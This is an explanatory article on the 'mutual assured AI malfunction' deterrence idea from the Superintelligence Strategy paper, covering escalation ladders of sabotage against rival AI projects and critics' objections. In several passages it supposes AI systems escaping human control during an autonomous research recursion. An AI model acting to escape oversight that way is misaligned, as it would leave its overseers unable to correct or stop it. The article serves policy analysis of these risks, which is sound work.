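# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as Deterrent and Fallback in the Superintelligence Strategy Paper

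## What is the Superintelligence Strategy paper, and how does deterrence work?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a condition in which any state that seeks dominance through artificial intelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. Rivals' methods range from spying and hidden sabotage to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, military strikes on datacentres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the term in *Superintelligence Strategy* and modelled it on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. They think the leading AI powers are already in this condition, and they propose ways to keep it stable.

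### The paper and its authors

Dan Hendrycks was director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was cofounder and chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington organisation. Goldman (2025) described the organisation's trade fair for the defence and technology industries in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, published that June. Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models.

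The press took the paper first of all as a warning. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reported the three men's view that running the AI race like the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb could backfire. They had a real proposal in mind. A congressional commission had suggested such a programme in November 2024, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025), and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had begun to call the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project". In the post that announced the paper, Hendrycks (2025), in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, called the idea "ill-advised", on the ground that rival states would sabotage it. (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence.)

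The paper came out in the first week of March 2025 in a standard version and a longer expert version. A much shorter version of the argument ran the same week as a TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* recommended the expert version to people who work on policy. Hendrycks and colleagues posted that version to a public archive on 7 March and revised it on 14 April.

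The strategy has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence, which includes MAIM, aims to make each great power expect sabotage if it tries to seize dominance, so that none of them tries. Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, whom the authors think no threat can reliably deter. It would do this by tracking high-end AI chips much as governments track uranium, guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) against theft, and having developers build in safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness aims to strengthen the state itself by bringing AI into the armed forces, making chips at home instead of relying on Taiwan, writing laws for AI agents, and softening the political disruption that automation causes.

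It is hard to say how far the paper recommends sabotage rather than only predicting it. Its abstract presents MAIM as a description of the present, and an appendix of questions and answers denies that the authors are advocating attacks. But TIME carried the stronger sentence that the US "must make clear" that a rival's destabilising AI project will provoke retaliation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's lobbying arm, similarly describes the paper as "a call to action" in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*. These positions are compatible because someone can recommend threatening sabotage while hoping that nobody ever has to carry it out, as people who favour deterrence ordinarily do.

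### Why sabotage is the standing fallback

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their plan with three others: leaving AI developers alone, agreeing on a moratorium, and letting one country race ahead to a monopoly. Any party can break a moratorium, so whoever proposes one needs to explain what happens if someone does.

One answer is to enforce the agreement with airstrikes. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would be willing to bomb a datacentre that defied it. David Abecassis opens with this proposal in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI.

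Superintelligence Strategy argues that MAIM does not have to wait for "lengthy treaty negotiations", because each state can rely on its own spies, hackers and armed forces, and can decide alone when to use them. Agreements may come later. According to the paper, the threat of sabotage should even help produce them, by giving states leverage to demand inspections of each other's projects. Sabotage also remains available as a fallback, which a state keeps ready in case talks fail, a government signs and then cheats, or a rival does not show restraint. The threat of sabotage should persuade a rival to hold back, and if the rival goes ahead anyway, carrying it out should stop the project.

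### What the states are supposed to fear

*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is much harder to achieve than AI that matches a skilled professional at some kinds of work, and a state could have very useful AI for years without reaching superintelligence.

The authors worry most about a route they call an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. In the paper's illustration, developers make 10,000 copies of an AI that can do AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Together, the copies provide the working time of a million human researchers, though progress would not go a million times faster, since experiments also need chips and time to run. Because a recursion must be fully autonomous, researchers who use AI to write code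 or suggest experiments but still choose the direction themselves are not running one, however much faster the tools make them.

If such a project succeeded and its owners kept control of the result, the authors think it might give them a strategic monopoly, meaning power so complete that the state's rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, would be subject to its will. Hendrycks describes this as "complete power to shape [the world's] fate" and concedes that it probably requires a way around MAD, which he calls "a high bar". A state that can still destroy an opponent's cities is not at that opponent's mercy, however capable the opponent's AI. The paper therefore discusses possible "superweapons", technical advances that would put nuclear deterrence in doubt.

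A rival's superintelligence project could also end in loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop the AI system. The danger would spread beyond the country that built the system, so the Center for AI Safety presents such a project as a threat to neighbouring countries whether or not its builders keep control. The paper argues that states will therefore turn to sabotage.

### Deterrence from the beginning

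Deterrence means persuading someone not to act. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, defines it as holding coercive means in reserve to influence what an adversary expects to gain or lose. It differs from compellence, which uses threats to make someone do something they otherwise wouldn't. For example, warning someone to stay out of a field is deterrence, while threatening them to make them leave it is compellence.

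McCallion illustrates deterrence with an example from Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of the theory in the nuclear age. A person with a gun tells an intruder, "One more step and I'll shoot." This sentence contains nearly all of the theory. The next step is the red line, the action that will trigger a response, and the threat is to shoot. The threat works only if the intruder believes that the speaker has both the capability to carry it out (the gun is loaded and the speaker can aim) and the will to pull the trigger. Being shot must also matter more to the intruder than whatever they would gain by crossing the room.

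Schelling pointed out that the sentence also has an unspoken second half: "And if you stop I won't." McCallion calls this assurance and thinks foreign-policy hawks tend to forget it. An intruder who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stand still and some reason to try to grab the gun.

Deterrence between states has the same parts, but they are harder to see. MIRI uses the example of the American effort to keep China from invading Taiwan. China is the deterred party, and the US, often with allies, is the deterrer. The red line is the start of a large-scale attack, which the US leaves implicit under its policy of strategic ambiguity. The threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic damage. Beijing must believe it would lose more from an attack than it would gain by taking the island. Because deterrence depends on the other side's judgement, a state that is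 able and willing to carry out its threat can still fail to deter if the other side doubts it.

### Denial or punishment, prevention or preemption

Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it likely to fail, as a bank vault does when robbers cannot open it in the time they have. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty beyond the failure of the action itself, such as prison, so that even a successful robbery would leave the robber worse off. In international politics, MIRI's example of denial is sending weapons to an ally so that it can fight off an invader, and its example of punishment is the threat of economic sanctions.

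Sabotage that wrecks only an AI project counts as deterrence by denial, because the state that started the project loses it and gets no superintelligence. Attacking a country's other assets in response to its AI project counts as deterrence by punishment. Abecassis, drawing on the political scientist Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less escalatory, provided the deterrer can make the action fail.

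The paper's argument also depends on the difference in timing between preemptive and preventive attacks. A preemptive attack responds to a threat that the attacker believes is imminent. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian forces had massed in the Sinai. A preventive attack aims to stop a threat that may arise later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osiraq reactor in 1981, years before it could have yielded a weapon. Preventive attacks are harder to justify, both legally and to other governments, because the attacker acts on a forecast.

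Writers on MAIM use "preventive" and "preemptive" loosely. The paper's abstract uses the term "preventive sabotage", the TIME op-ed uses "preemptive sabotage", and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe states threatening to "preemptively sabotage" projects that look like imminent threats. By the usual definitions, an attack is preventive if the project is still well short of superintelligence, and preemptive only if the project is close to completion.

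### MAD and the treaty that limited defences

The US was the only country with the atomic bomb until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Two arsenals alone do not make a stable standoff. If each side can destroy the other's weapons on the ground, each has a reason to shoot first, and to shoot early in a crisis for fear that the other is about to. Over the following decades, as McCallion recounts, both countries built enough weapons, and put enough of them where an enemy could not reliably destroy them (above all on submarines), that neither could hope to disarm the other by surprise. Each had a secure second strike, meaning it could retaliate with forces that survived a first attack. A country that struck first would then be destroyed in return, perhaps half an hour later, which is what "assured" refers to in mutual assured destruction.

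This arrangement even led the US and the Soviet Union to agree to leave their own cities open to attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which they signed in 1972, allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site.

For example, suppose that each country has 1,000 missiles, and that a surprise attack by the first would destroy 900 of the second's. The remaining 100 could still ruin the first country, so it doesn't attack. Now suppose the first country builds a shield that can stop 100 missiles. If the second country launched its full force, 900 missiles would still get through, but the shield could stop all 100 that survive a surprise attack. The shield therefore protects the first country well only if it strikes first. Knowing this, the second country may build thousands more missiles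 or decide to strike first itself.

International relations scholars call the general form of this problem the security dilemma. Steps that one state takes for its own safety look to another like preparations for attack, and the other state's response makes both less safe. According to McCallion, the combined American and Soviet arsenals peaked at nearly 70,000 warheads, despite several arms control agreements. The US withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

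Hendrycks and colleagues apply the treaty's logic to keeping MAIM stable. In their account, the standoff depends on each side's AI projects, rather than its population, staying vulnerable to attack. Hardening, which means burying, dispersing or guarding AI projects to protect them against theft, sabotage or attack, then plays roughly the same role as the missile shield.

### Seven conditions for deterrence to succeed

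Using Mazarr's work among others, Abecassis turned the parts of deterrence into a checklist for MIRI. A deterrent succeeds when all seven of these conditions hold:

1. The deterred party cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. If there is a way round the line, the threat never comes into play.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line and detect accurately when someone crosses it.
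3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly, so that the other side knows where it must stop.
4. The deterrer's capability is credible: the other side believes that the deterrer has the technical means to do what it threatens.
5. The deterrer's will is credible: the other side believes that the deterrer would go through with it, in spite of what the response would cost the deterrer itself.
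6. The threat is potent enough to outweigh the net gains that the deterred party could expect from the action. The bigger the prize, the heavier the threat has to be.
7. The deterred party responds sufficiently to costs and benefits. It need not be perfectly rational, but it must take consequences into account when it decides.

In MAIM, the governments of the US and China each fill both roles in the checklist, since each is trying to deter the other. The unwanted action is a "destabilizing" AI project, one that could upset the balance of power. The response is a maiming attack, the paper's term for any attack meant to disable or degrade a rival's AI project. States would choose the attack from an escalation ladder, a list of hostile actions ordered from mild and hidden to severe and open. Hendrycks has proposed the intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human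 in the loop, as an example of a red line.

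## Why would states sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, and do they act as if they would?

The argument that states would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence has five steps:

1. A state that alone has superintelligence, and controls it, can dominate all the others.
2. A state that builds superintelligence and loses control of it endangers all the others too.
3. So a project to build superintelligence threatens the builder's rivals whether it succeeds or fails.
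4. Those rivals are able to disable the project before it finishes.
5. So they will disable it, or threaten to, and a government that expects this will not start.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers might develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons that its rivals could not match. They think its speed would matter more than any single weapon, because it could keep fielding new ones faster than rivals could counter them. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares the rivals' position to that of the Aztecs facing the Conquistadors.

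A state with superintelligence could promise to use it peacefully, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia, for one, would be reassured by American promises. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the published debate, explains that such a promise is hard to make convincing because international pressure, which normally helps hold a government to its word, would no longer work on a country far ahead of every rival. As a partial remedy, the US could write into its AI models' specifications that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a new AI without that safeguard. Delaney suspects that the US would be reluctant to accept such a strict limit.

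The second step holds even if the builder is not hostile, its lead is small, and nobody can turn superintelligence into dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think even the builder's allies would have reason for grave concern, because an intelligence recursion would run with very little human oversight. But the step depends on governments believing that people could lose control of an AI system, and a government that believed this about its rival's project would have to worry about its own. So Delaney expects that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own development in exchange for an American slowdown.

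The third step may not hold. Two countries might reach superintelligence at nearly the same time, so that neither dominates, or a project might spend billions of dollars and produce nothing remarkable. Rivals have clear reason to fear a project only if it looks likely to gain a long lead or escape control.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the present state of the industry as evidence that a state could disable a rival's project. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Developers could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money they would rather spend on AI.

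The last step depends on what governments believe about one another. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on the paper, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that everyone would have to be confident that at least one other major player takes superintelligence seriously, that some state is ready to stop anyone who pursues it, and that the attempt to stop them would either succeed or end in total war. He argues that MAIM would not exist without these shared beliefs, just as MAD would not have.

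### The strategies the paper rejects

"Superintelligence Strategy" applies this reasoning to a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Its flowchart branches on whether China sabotages the project, whether the project outpaces China's own efforts, whether the US keeps control of a recursion, and whether the result is superintelligence or a superweapon. In one example path, the project escapes sabotage, pulls ahead of China and keeps its recursion under control, but produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, but Beijing still condemns the project as a bid for strategic monopoly, and the two countries escalate.

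In this example, the attempt alone is enough to provoke the rival. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that such a project would typically end in extreme escalation, and that the worst foreseeable outcome is omnicide, the killing of everyone.

Mowshowitz finds the flowchart too pessimistic. Its path ends in war only if China considers superintelligence threatening enough to risk war over before anyone has built it, and "it takes a lot of conviction to risk everything over something like that." A successful strike also would not automatically lead to further escalation. Mowshowitz still thinks a race would be unwise, partly because it would push China to try much harder than it had been.

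The authors' case against a Manhattan Project rests only partly on the flowchart. Hendrycks argues that rivals would easily find and target its datacentres. Many researchers at American AI companies have backgrounds and family in rival countries, and many others could not get a security clearance. Protecting the project from a superpower's spies would also slow it down, which would defeat much of the purpose of racing.

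A hands-off strategy would place no restrictions on AI developers, their chips or their models. *Superintelligence Strategy* says this is neither credible nor coherent from a national security standpoint. Such a strategy has no way to stop a terrorist from getting help with a bioweapon, or a rival state from stealing a model.

The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium because states cannot reliably check that others are complying. Armed forces also want some of the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid. Each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue its own work.

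This objection applies to a moratorium that relies on trust. Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt without a robust way to detect and prevent violations, and they hope MAIM will lead to one. MAIM could therefore be used to enforce a binding moratorium, though it is an alternative to a voluntary one. That brings it closer to Yudkowsky's proposal than the paper's list of rival strategies suggests.

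### Would one state pull far ahead?

Most published disagreement with the argument's premises concerns the first, that sole possession of superintelligence brings dominance. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, give three reasons to doubt it. AI may keep improving without a sudden jump, as it did from 2022 to 2025, when they estimate China stayed about six months behind the US. China could probably steal an American model. A country that trails in AI could also protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a second-strike capability.

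Defenders of the paper reply that a short lead can become a large gap in capability. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" once AI systems help to make smarter ones. They also quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on the prospect of doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month.

Suppose two projects are three months apart and the leader starts a recursion. At a decade of research per year, it would complete two and a half years' worth before its rival began. At a decade per month, it would complete 30 years' worth in the same three months.

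One of the paper's defenders made the same point in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, and conceded that states would have less reason to sabotage a rival if the gap in capability were certain to stay small. This makes the disagreement much narrower, since both sides can accept that China is only months behind and still differ over how that gap would change if AI systems came to direct AI research themselves. The record from 2022 to 2025 cannot settle this, because people were still directing the research in those years.

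Delaney argues that MAIM works best when a recursion takes months to years. If it is very fast, China may not notice in time to do anything. If it is very slow, the US may never gain a decisive lead, so China would have nothing to prevent.

China might also steal the leader's model to catch up. The commenter would count this as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. That stretches the term, since the theft doesn't damage the victim's project. But Delaney notes that China has fewer AI chips, so it might fall behind even with the same models.

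Mazarr raises a different doubt in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written in early 2026 for RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive in some fields long before others. Biology and strategic decision-making, for instance, may be too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where AI makes discoveries, people must still validate them and factories must make the resulting products, which could take years. If so, no single moment would give one state an absolute advantage.

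The need for factories would delay a missile shield, which requires interceptors and radars, much more than it would delay a cyberweapon.

Any new weapon would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, and Delaney gives examples of why this might be hard even with early superintelligence. A government can protect its nuclear command systems from many cyberattacks by disconnecting them from outside networks. An attacker might use swarms of tiny drones to jam missile launchers, but would probably miss some, which could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch in retaliation.

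So one state gains a monopoly only if its recursion opens a large gap and it then finds a way around its rivals' nuclear weapons. Meeting both conditions would be hard, but a threatened government could act without being sure that its rival will meet them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot stake their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research, and Mazarr accepts that perceptions count at least as much as reality in any strategic balance.

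The more severe the sabotage, the surer a government needs to be that AI will be decisive. Hacking a rival's AI company is cheap and already fairly normal, so a slight worry might justify it. Wildeford and Delaney think a government would need very high confidence before it took hostile action on the scale of bombing a datacentre in a nuclear-armed country. A commenter under Delaney's review put the chance that China would use the milder methods at about 95% and the chance of direct strikes at about 20%, and thought China's ordinary wish to keep up with the US would be enough to motivate the milder ones. Doubts about whether AI would bring dominance therefore weaken the case for expecting severe attacks more than the case for expecting covert ones.

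### Is MAIM a prediction or a recommendation?

Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether the paper was predicting sabotage or calling for it, and assessed only the prediction. In a later review, Delaney writes that the paper defends both a descriptive claim and a normative one. The descriptive claim is that the US will not develop superintelligence alone, because Chinese threats or attacks will prevent it. The normative claim is that the safest realistic course is for both countries to advance slowly together under the continuing threat of sabotage, and that people should try to bring this about.

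Superintelligence Strategy has changed its wording on sabotage. The executive summary circulated in March 2025 said that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The version now in the public archive says that they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The new wording describes a threat instead of an attack, and narrows the targets from all competing projects to those that would upset the balance of power.

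The revision looks more like a clarification than a change of mind. In the week of the launch, the authors' TIME op-ed already described rivals who "might turn to threatening sabotage rather than cede power", and the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that rivals would probably "threaten or employ" it. The revised sentence also fits better with the denial in the paper's appendix.

The commenter who defended the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's essay agreed that the paper "could have been clearer" on this question, and divided it into a descriptive part and a normative part. The descriptive part is that large AI projects are now vulnerable and states have reasons to attack some of them. The normative part is that states should keep projects vulnerable as the technology changes, for example by agreeing not to harden them or by keeping their chips in a few large datacentres.

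Delaney puts numbers on the prediction, with the US as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to become almost powerless if the US alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both hold, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |
| All three happen | about 25% |

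These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and some readers of the review thought them too low while others thought them too high. The commenter who expected covert attacks put the first figure at 90% and the overall chance of the milder kinds of sabotage at roughly 60%. Another was much more sceptical than Delaney that China's leaders would expect superintelligence to end their rule.

The second row also omits the outcome that supporters of deterrence most want, in which the US expects sabotage and so never races. Delaney mentions this possibility, but the row's estimate counts only delays caused by attacks, and in this case there would be no attacks.

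Whether states *should* behave this way is a separate question from how likely they are to do so. Delaney compares three possible futures: a US-China war over AI that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown by both countries, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not oppose. Someone who thinks AI developers are very unlikely to make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get that pause, while someone more afraid of nuclear winter may not. People also disagree about how much worse a future shared with China would be than one the US dominated.

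Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object on moral grounds, calling threats to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. Their reply is more convincing when the target is a project that openly seeks a monopoly than when it is a company building a better commercial product, though both might use much the same chips and many of the same methods.

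### How have governments behaved so far?

The paper's abstract says that MAIM "already describes" the AI superpowers' situation. Its executive summary says more cautiously that the world is "already approaching" something like MAD. As Mowshowitz observes, the stronger claim is trivially true in one sense, because a nuclear war would presumably shut down everyone's AI projects. The paper's claim is more specific. It holds that states have ways to stop a project without a nuclear war and would use them.

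Evidence about what governments believe gives this claim little support. In early 2026 Mazarr judged that neither the US nor China seemed to be thinking in these terms, despite the "breakneck pace" of investment in both. American officials and AI leaders assumed that they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports on Chinese official perceptions agreed that Chinese experts did not expect to face a profound strategic disadvantage soon. They expected a gradual competition in which using AI across the economy mattered as much as having the best model, and they expected China's open models to win it lasting influence abroad.

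Delaney adds that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's approach of building ever larger language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, American progress might catch China by surprise. The reader who doubted Delaney's 70% said this could happen because China's leaders are fairly old officials who rose through the party, and the heads of technology companies can always assure them that China is only slightly behind.

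Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, write that many American national security analysts already understand the stakes and that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are just as alert. This assumption may be prudent for American policy planners, but it isn't evidence about China. Their stronger argument is that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job, even when the stakes are low, so they could begin without any theory of superintelligence. This makes espionage and preparation for cyberattacks quite likely, but it does not show that a head of government would order an attack.

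Declared nuclear policy gives the trailing state a reason to hesitate before sabotaging its rival. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The review was not about AI, but China would have to consider it before trying to cripple American datacentres.

States have sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear programme and sometimes held back. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and Israel's strike on Osiraq in Iraq is an older example. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz points out that states have rarely carried out such strikes even when they made strategic sense, and that North Korea built its bomb after correctly guessing that nobody would go far enough to stop it. The US also did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its own nuclear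 monopoly, although one of Delaney's commenters recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann had urged a preemptive nuclear strike on Moscow.

Governments today see training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a datacentre as far beyond what is acceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. The example shows that a norm in favour of sabotage could develop, but it also suggests how much may have to happen first, since a world war and the use of two atomic bombs came between 1930 and the era of MAD.

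At the end of the MIRI essay, Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, nobody yet sees threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. US restrictions on advanced chip sales show that a government will slow a rival's AI when it can do so openly and from its own territory. But the leading country is using these controls against the one behind, which tends to widen the gap, whereas the attack expected under MAIM would come from the trailing state and aim to close it.

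The simplest answer to Abecassis is that it is too early for states to resort to sabotage. Nobody is known to have started a full recursion, China has seemed to be only months behind, and a trailing state that can copy or steal has no need to attack. Governments may also not believe that superintelligence is coming, or may fear retaliation too much to act. MIRI suggests that a government may let its own AI companies press ahead because it worries that interfering would make it lose the race. Some sabotage may already be happening in secret. Mowshowitz presumes that the US is preparing cyberattacks on AI datacentres but has no knowledge of it.

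These explanations lead to different expectations. If it is too early, governments should start issuing warnings as AI takes over more of the work of AI research. If they don't believe in superintelligence, they will stay quiet even then, at least until something shocks them. One of Delaney's commenters expects China's indifference to fade once AI systems are useful for hacking or making biological weapons, because attacks by criminals and foreign agencies would make the danger hard to ignore. Secret sabotage would be the hardest explanation to confirm from outside. It would also do little to deter unless the victim noticed it and understood the reason for it.

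A supporter of MAIM could answer that successful deterrence would also produce an absence of sabotage, since there is no need to attack a project that rivals are too afraid to start. But that would require someone to be holding back out of fear now, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves report that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion.

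## What are the steps of the escalation ladder, and when is each one used?

Hendrycks and colleagues list five kinds of action that a state could take against a rival's AI project, starting with the mildest. It could spy on the project, sabotage it in secret, attack it openly with cyberweapons, strike it with physical force (a "kinetic" attack), or widen the conflict to matters unrelated to AI. A state escalates when a milder action fails or seems sure to fail.

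| Step | Immediate aim | What the target would notice | Line the attacker crosses | Denial or punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learn what the project is doing and where it is weak | Probably nothing | None that governments usually treat as an attack | Neither |
| Covert sabotage | Slow the project or spoil its results | Disappointing results with no clear cause | From watching to doing damage | Denial |
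| Overt cyberattack | Shut down a datacentre or its power supply | An obvious attack, though perhaps not whose | From hidden damage to open damage | Denial |
| Kinetic attack | Destroy a datacentre or the power plant that feeds it | Explosions on its own territory | From cyberattack to armed force | Denial |
| Broader hostilities | Make the rival's government give up the project | A crisis well beyond AI | From AI targets to other targets | Mostly punishment |

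The escalation ladder includes espionage because a state has to know what to attack. The state may then escalate because its spies found something alarming, or because they found nothing and it fears they missed something.

In covert sabotage, an insider or a hacker might tamper with a model's training so that the model performs worse than its developers expected. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Secrecy spares both governments a public crisis, but it also limits the damage, since a spectacular failure would reveal the sabotage. A state that cannot do enough harm in secret may turn to an overt cyberattack. The victim then knows it has been attacked, and the damage can reach people unconnected to AI, because a power plant that supplies a datacentre may also supply a town.

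If the project survives or recovers, some leaders may consider a kinetic attack, reasoning that letting a rival dominate or destroy the world would be worse. Governments usually treat such an attack on their territory as an act of war.

Broader hostilities are instead meant to persuade the rival's leaders to switch off datacentres that may still be running. The attacker threatens other things the rival values, or climbs the older escalation ladders that lead to conventional or nuclear war.

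*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar ladder, which runs from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of datacentres or chip supply chains. The most important chip factories are in Taiwan, so attacking them in a contest between two states would harm third parties who are not building superintelligence.

### Why climb one step at a time?

Abecassis gives two reasons for a state to start with milder methods. The target gets a chance to back down before the damage grows. The attacker learns whether it needs stronger methods, since it cannot be confident beforehand that the milder ones will work. Climbing the ladder may also make threats of worse action more credible, because the state will already have carried out a cyberattack.

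However, each step warns the target. A developer that discovers tampering will look for the way in and close it, and a government that loses one datacentre to a cyberattack will guard the others more closely. An attacker that cared only about wrecking the project might do better to start with its strongest option. The ladder makes sense for a state that would much rather have its rival back down than use force.

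### Making the ladder public

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to understand the ladder well before anyone uses it, because they worry that a government will mistake a limited attack on an AI project for the start of a larger war. If a cyberattack on a datacentre also cut power to a nearby naval base, the victim's generals might conclude that an invasion was coming. If the two governments had already spent years discussing AI sabotage, the generals would at least have another explanation to consider.

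States do not yet have a shared understanding of the escalation ladder. Wildeford and Delaney list shared expectations about escalation ladders among the things states would still have to build to uphold MAIM. A commenter on their essay who defended the paper suggested building these expectations through official (Track I) and unofficial (Track II) talks.

A government can publicise the ladder by announcing that it would sabotage an intelligence recursion, while keeping its methods secret. Hendrycks and Khoja think it can also leave the exact trigger vague. Their example is the possible American nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Nobody knows exactly what would trigger that response, and rivals seem reluctant to test it.

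But the same threat creates a problem for the ladder, because China could intend a limited cyberattack and the US could respond with a step near the top of its own, different ladder. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative US strategy of committing in advance to massive retaliation against any maiming attack. The paper's defender called this "effective hardening" and considered it plausible, though destabilising. China would therefore need to know how the US meant to respond to each step, as well as publishing its own ladder.

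### Cyberattacks before missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary" because they expect quieter methods to be enough, and they urge states to expand their cyber options to keep it that way. In TIME, they recommended that the US expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of rivals' AI programmes. If covert sabotage proved too weak, a government without good cyberweapons would have to choose between missiles and giving up.

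In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, and the situation would be "dangerously unstable". They question how vulnerable a large, well-funded project would be to cyberattack, particularly one backed by a state.

Some states may already lack the middle rungs of the ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Better American cyberweapons would not solve this problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* states that stability requires each side to have enough ability to sabotage the other's work and enough visibility into it.

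An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes measuring cyber readiness by counting the critical zero-days that could severely damage a major AI project. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. A government could track this number fairly easily, but it would be a poor guide to how long the capability would last, because one software update might remove several flaws at once and using a flaw tends to expose it.

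The count would also do little to deter by itself, because a rival cannot see it. Satellites can photograph missile silos, whereas a government could prove it had 20 zero-days only by revealing the flaws, which the rival would then fix.

If the US government stockpiles software flaws instead of disclosing them, it can also leave American AI companies exposed, because they may well use the same software as Chinese ones. This suits the deterrence part of the strategy, which needs both sides' projects to stay vulnerable, but it suits the nonproliferation part much less, since the same flaw might let a criminal group steal a model.

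### Datacentres away from cities

During the Cold War the superpowers put missile silos far from large cities, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to do the same with large datacentres. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says the purpose is to make it possible to target them "without civilian casualties". That is optimistic, since datacentres have staff, but an attack on a remote site would kill fewer people than one on a suburb. With fewer deaths, the attacked government would also be under less pressure to retaliate.

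Building datacentres in remote places also makes an attack on them easier to order. This partly helps deterrence, because a threat to bomb a datacentre in the desert is more believable than a threat to bomb one beside a hospital. Someone who mainly fears that a government will actually launch the missiles could reasonably see it as a drawback. The advice also works best if both the US and China follow it. If only the US moved its datacentres, its projects would become easier to attack while China's still had civilians living around them.

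### Sabotage as a message

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described a second use for the lower steps, in reply to critics who had argued that the threat of sabotage would not stop a determined rival from racing. Even if it did not, they answered, other states could use escalating interventions to "communicate rising discomfort" and show that they were willing to go further. If all other communication had failed, the rival would learn from an early attack that it had crossed a line.

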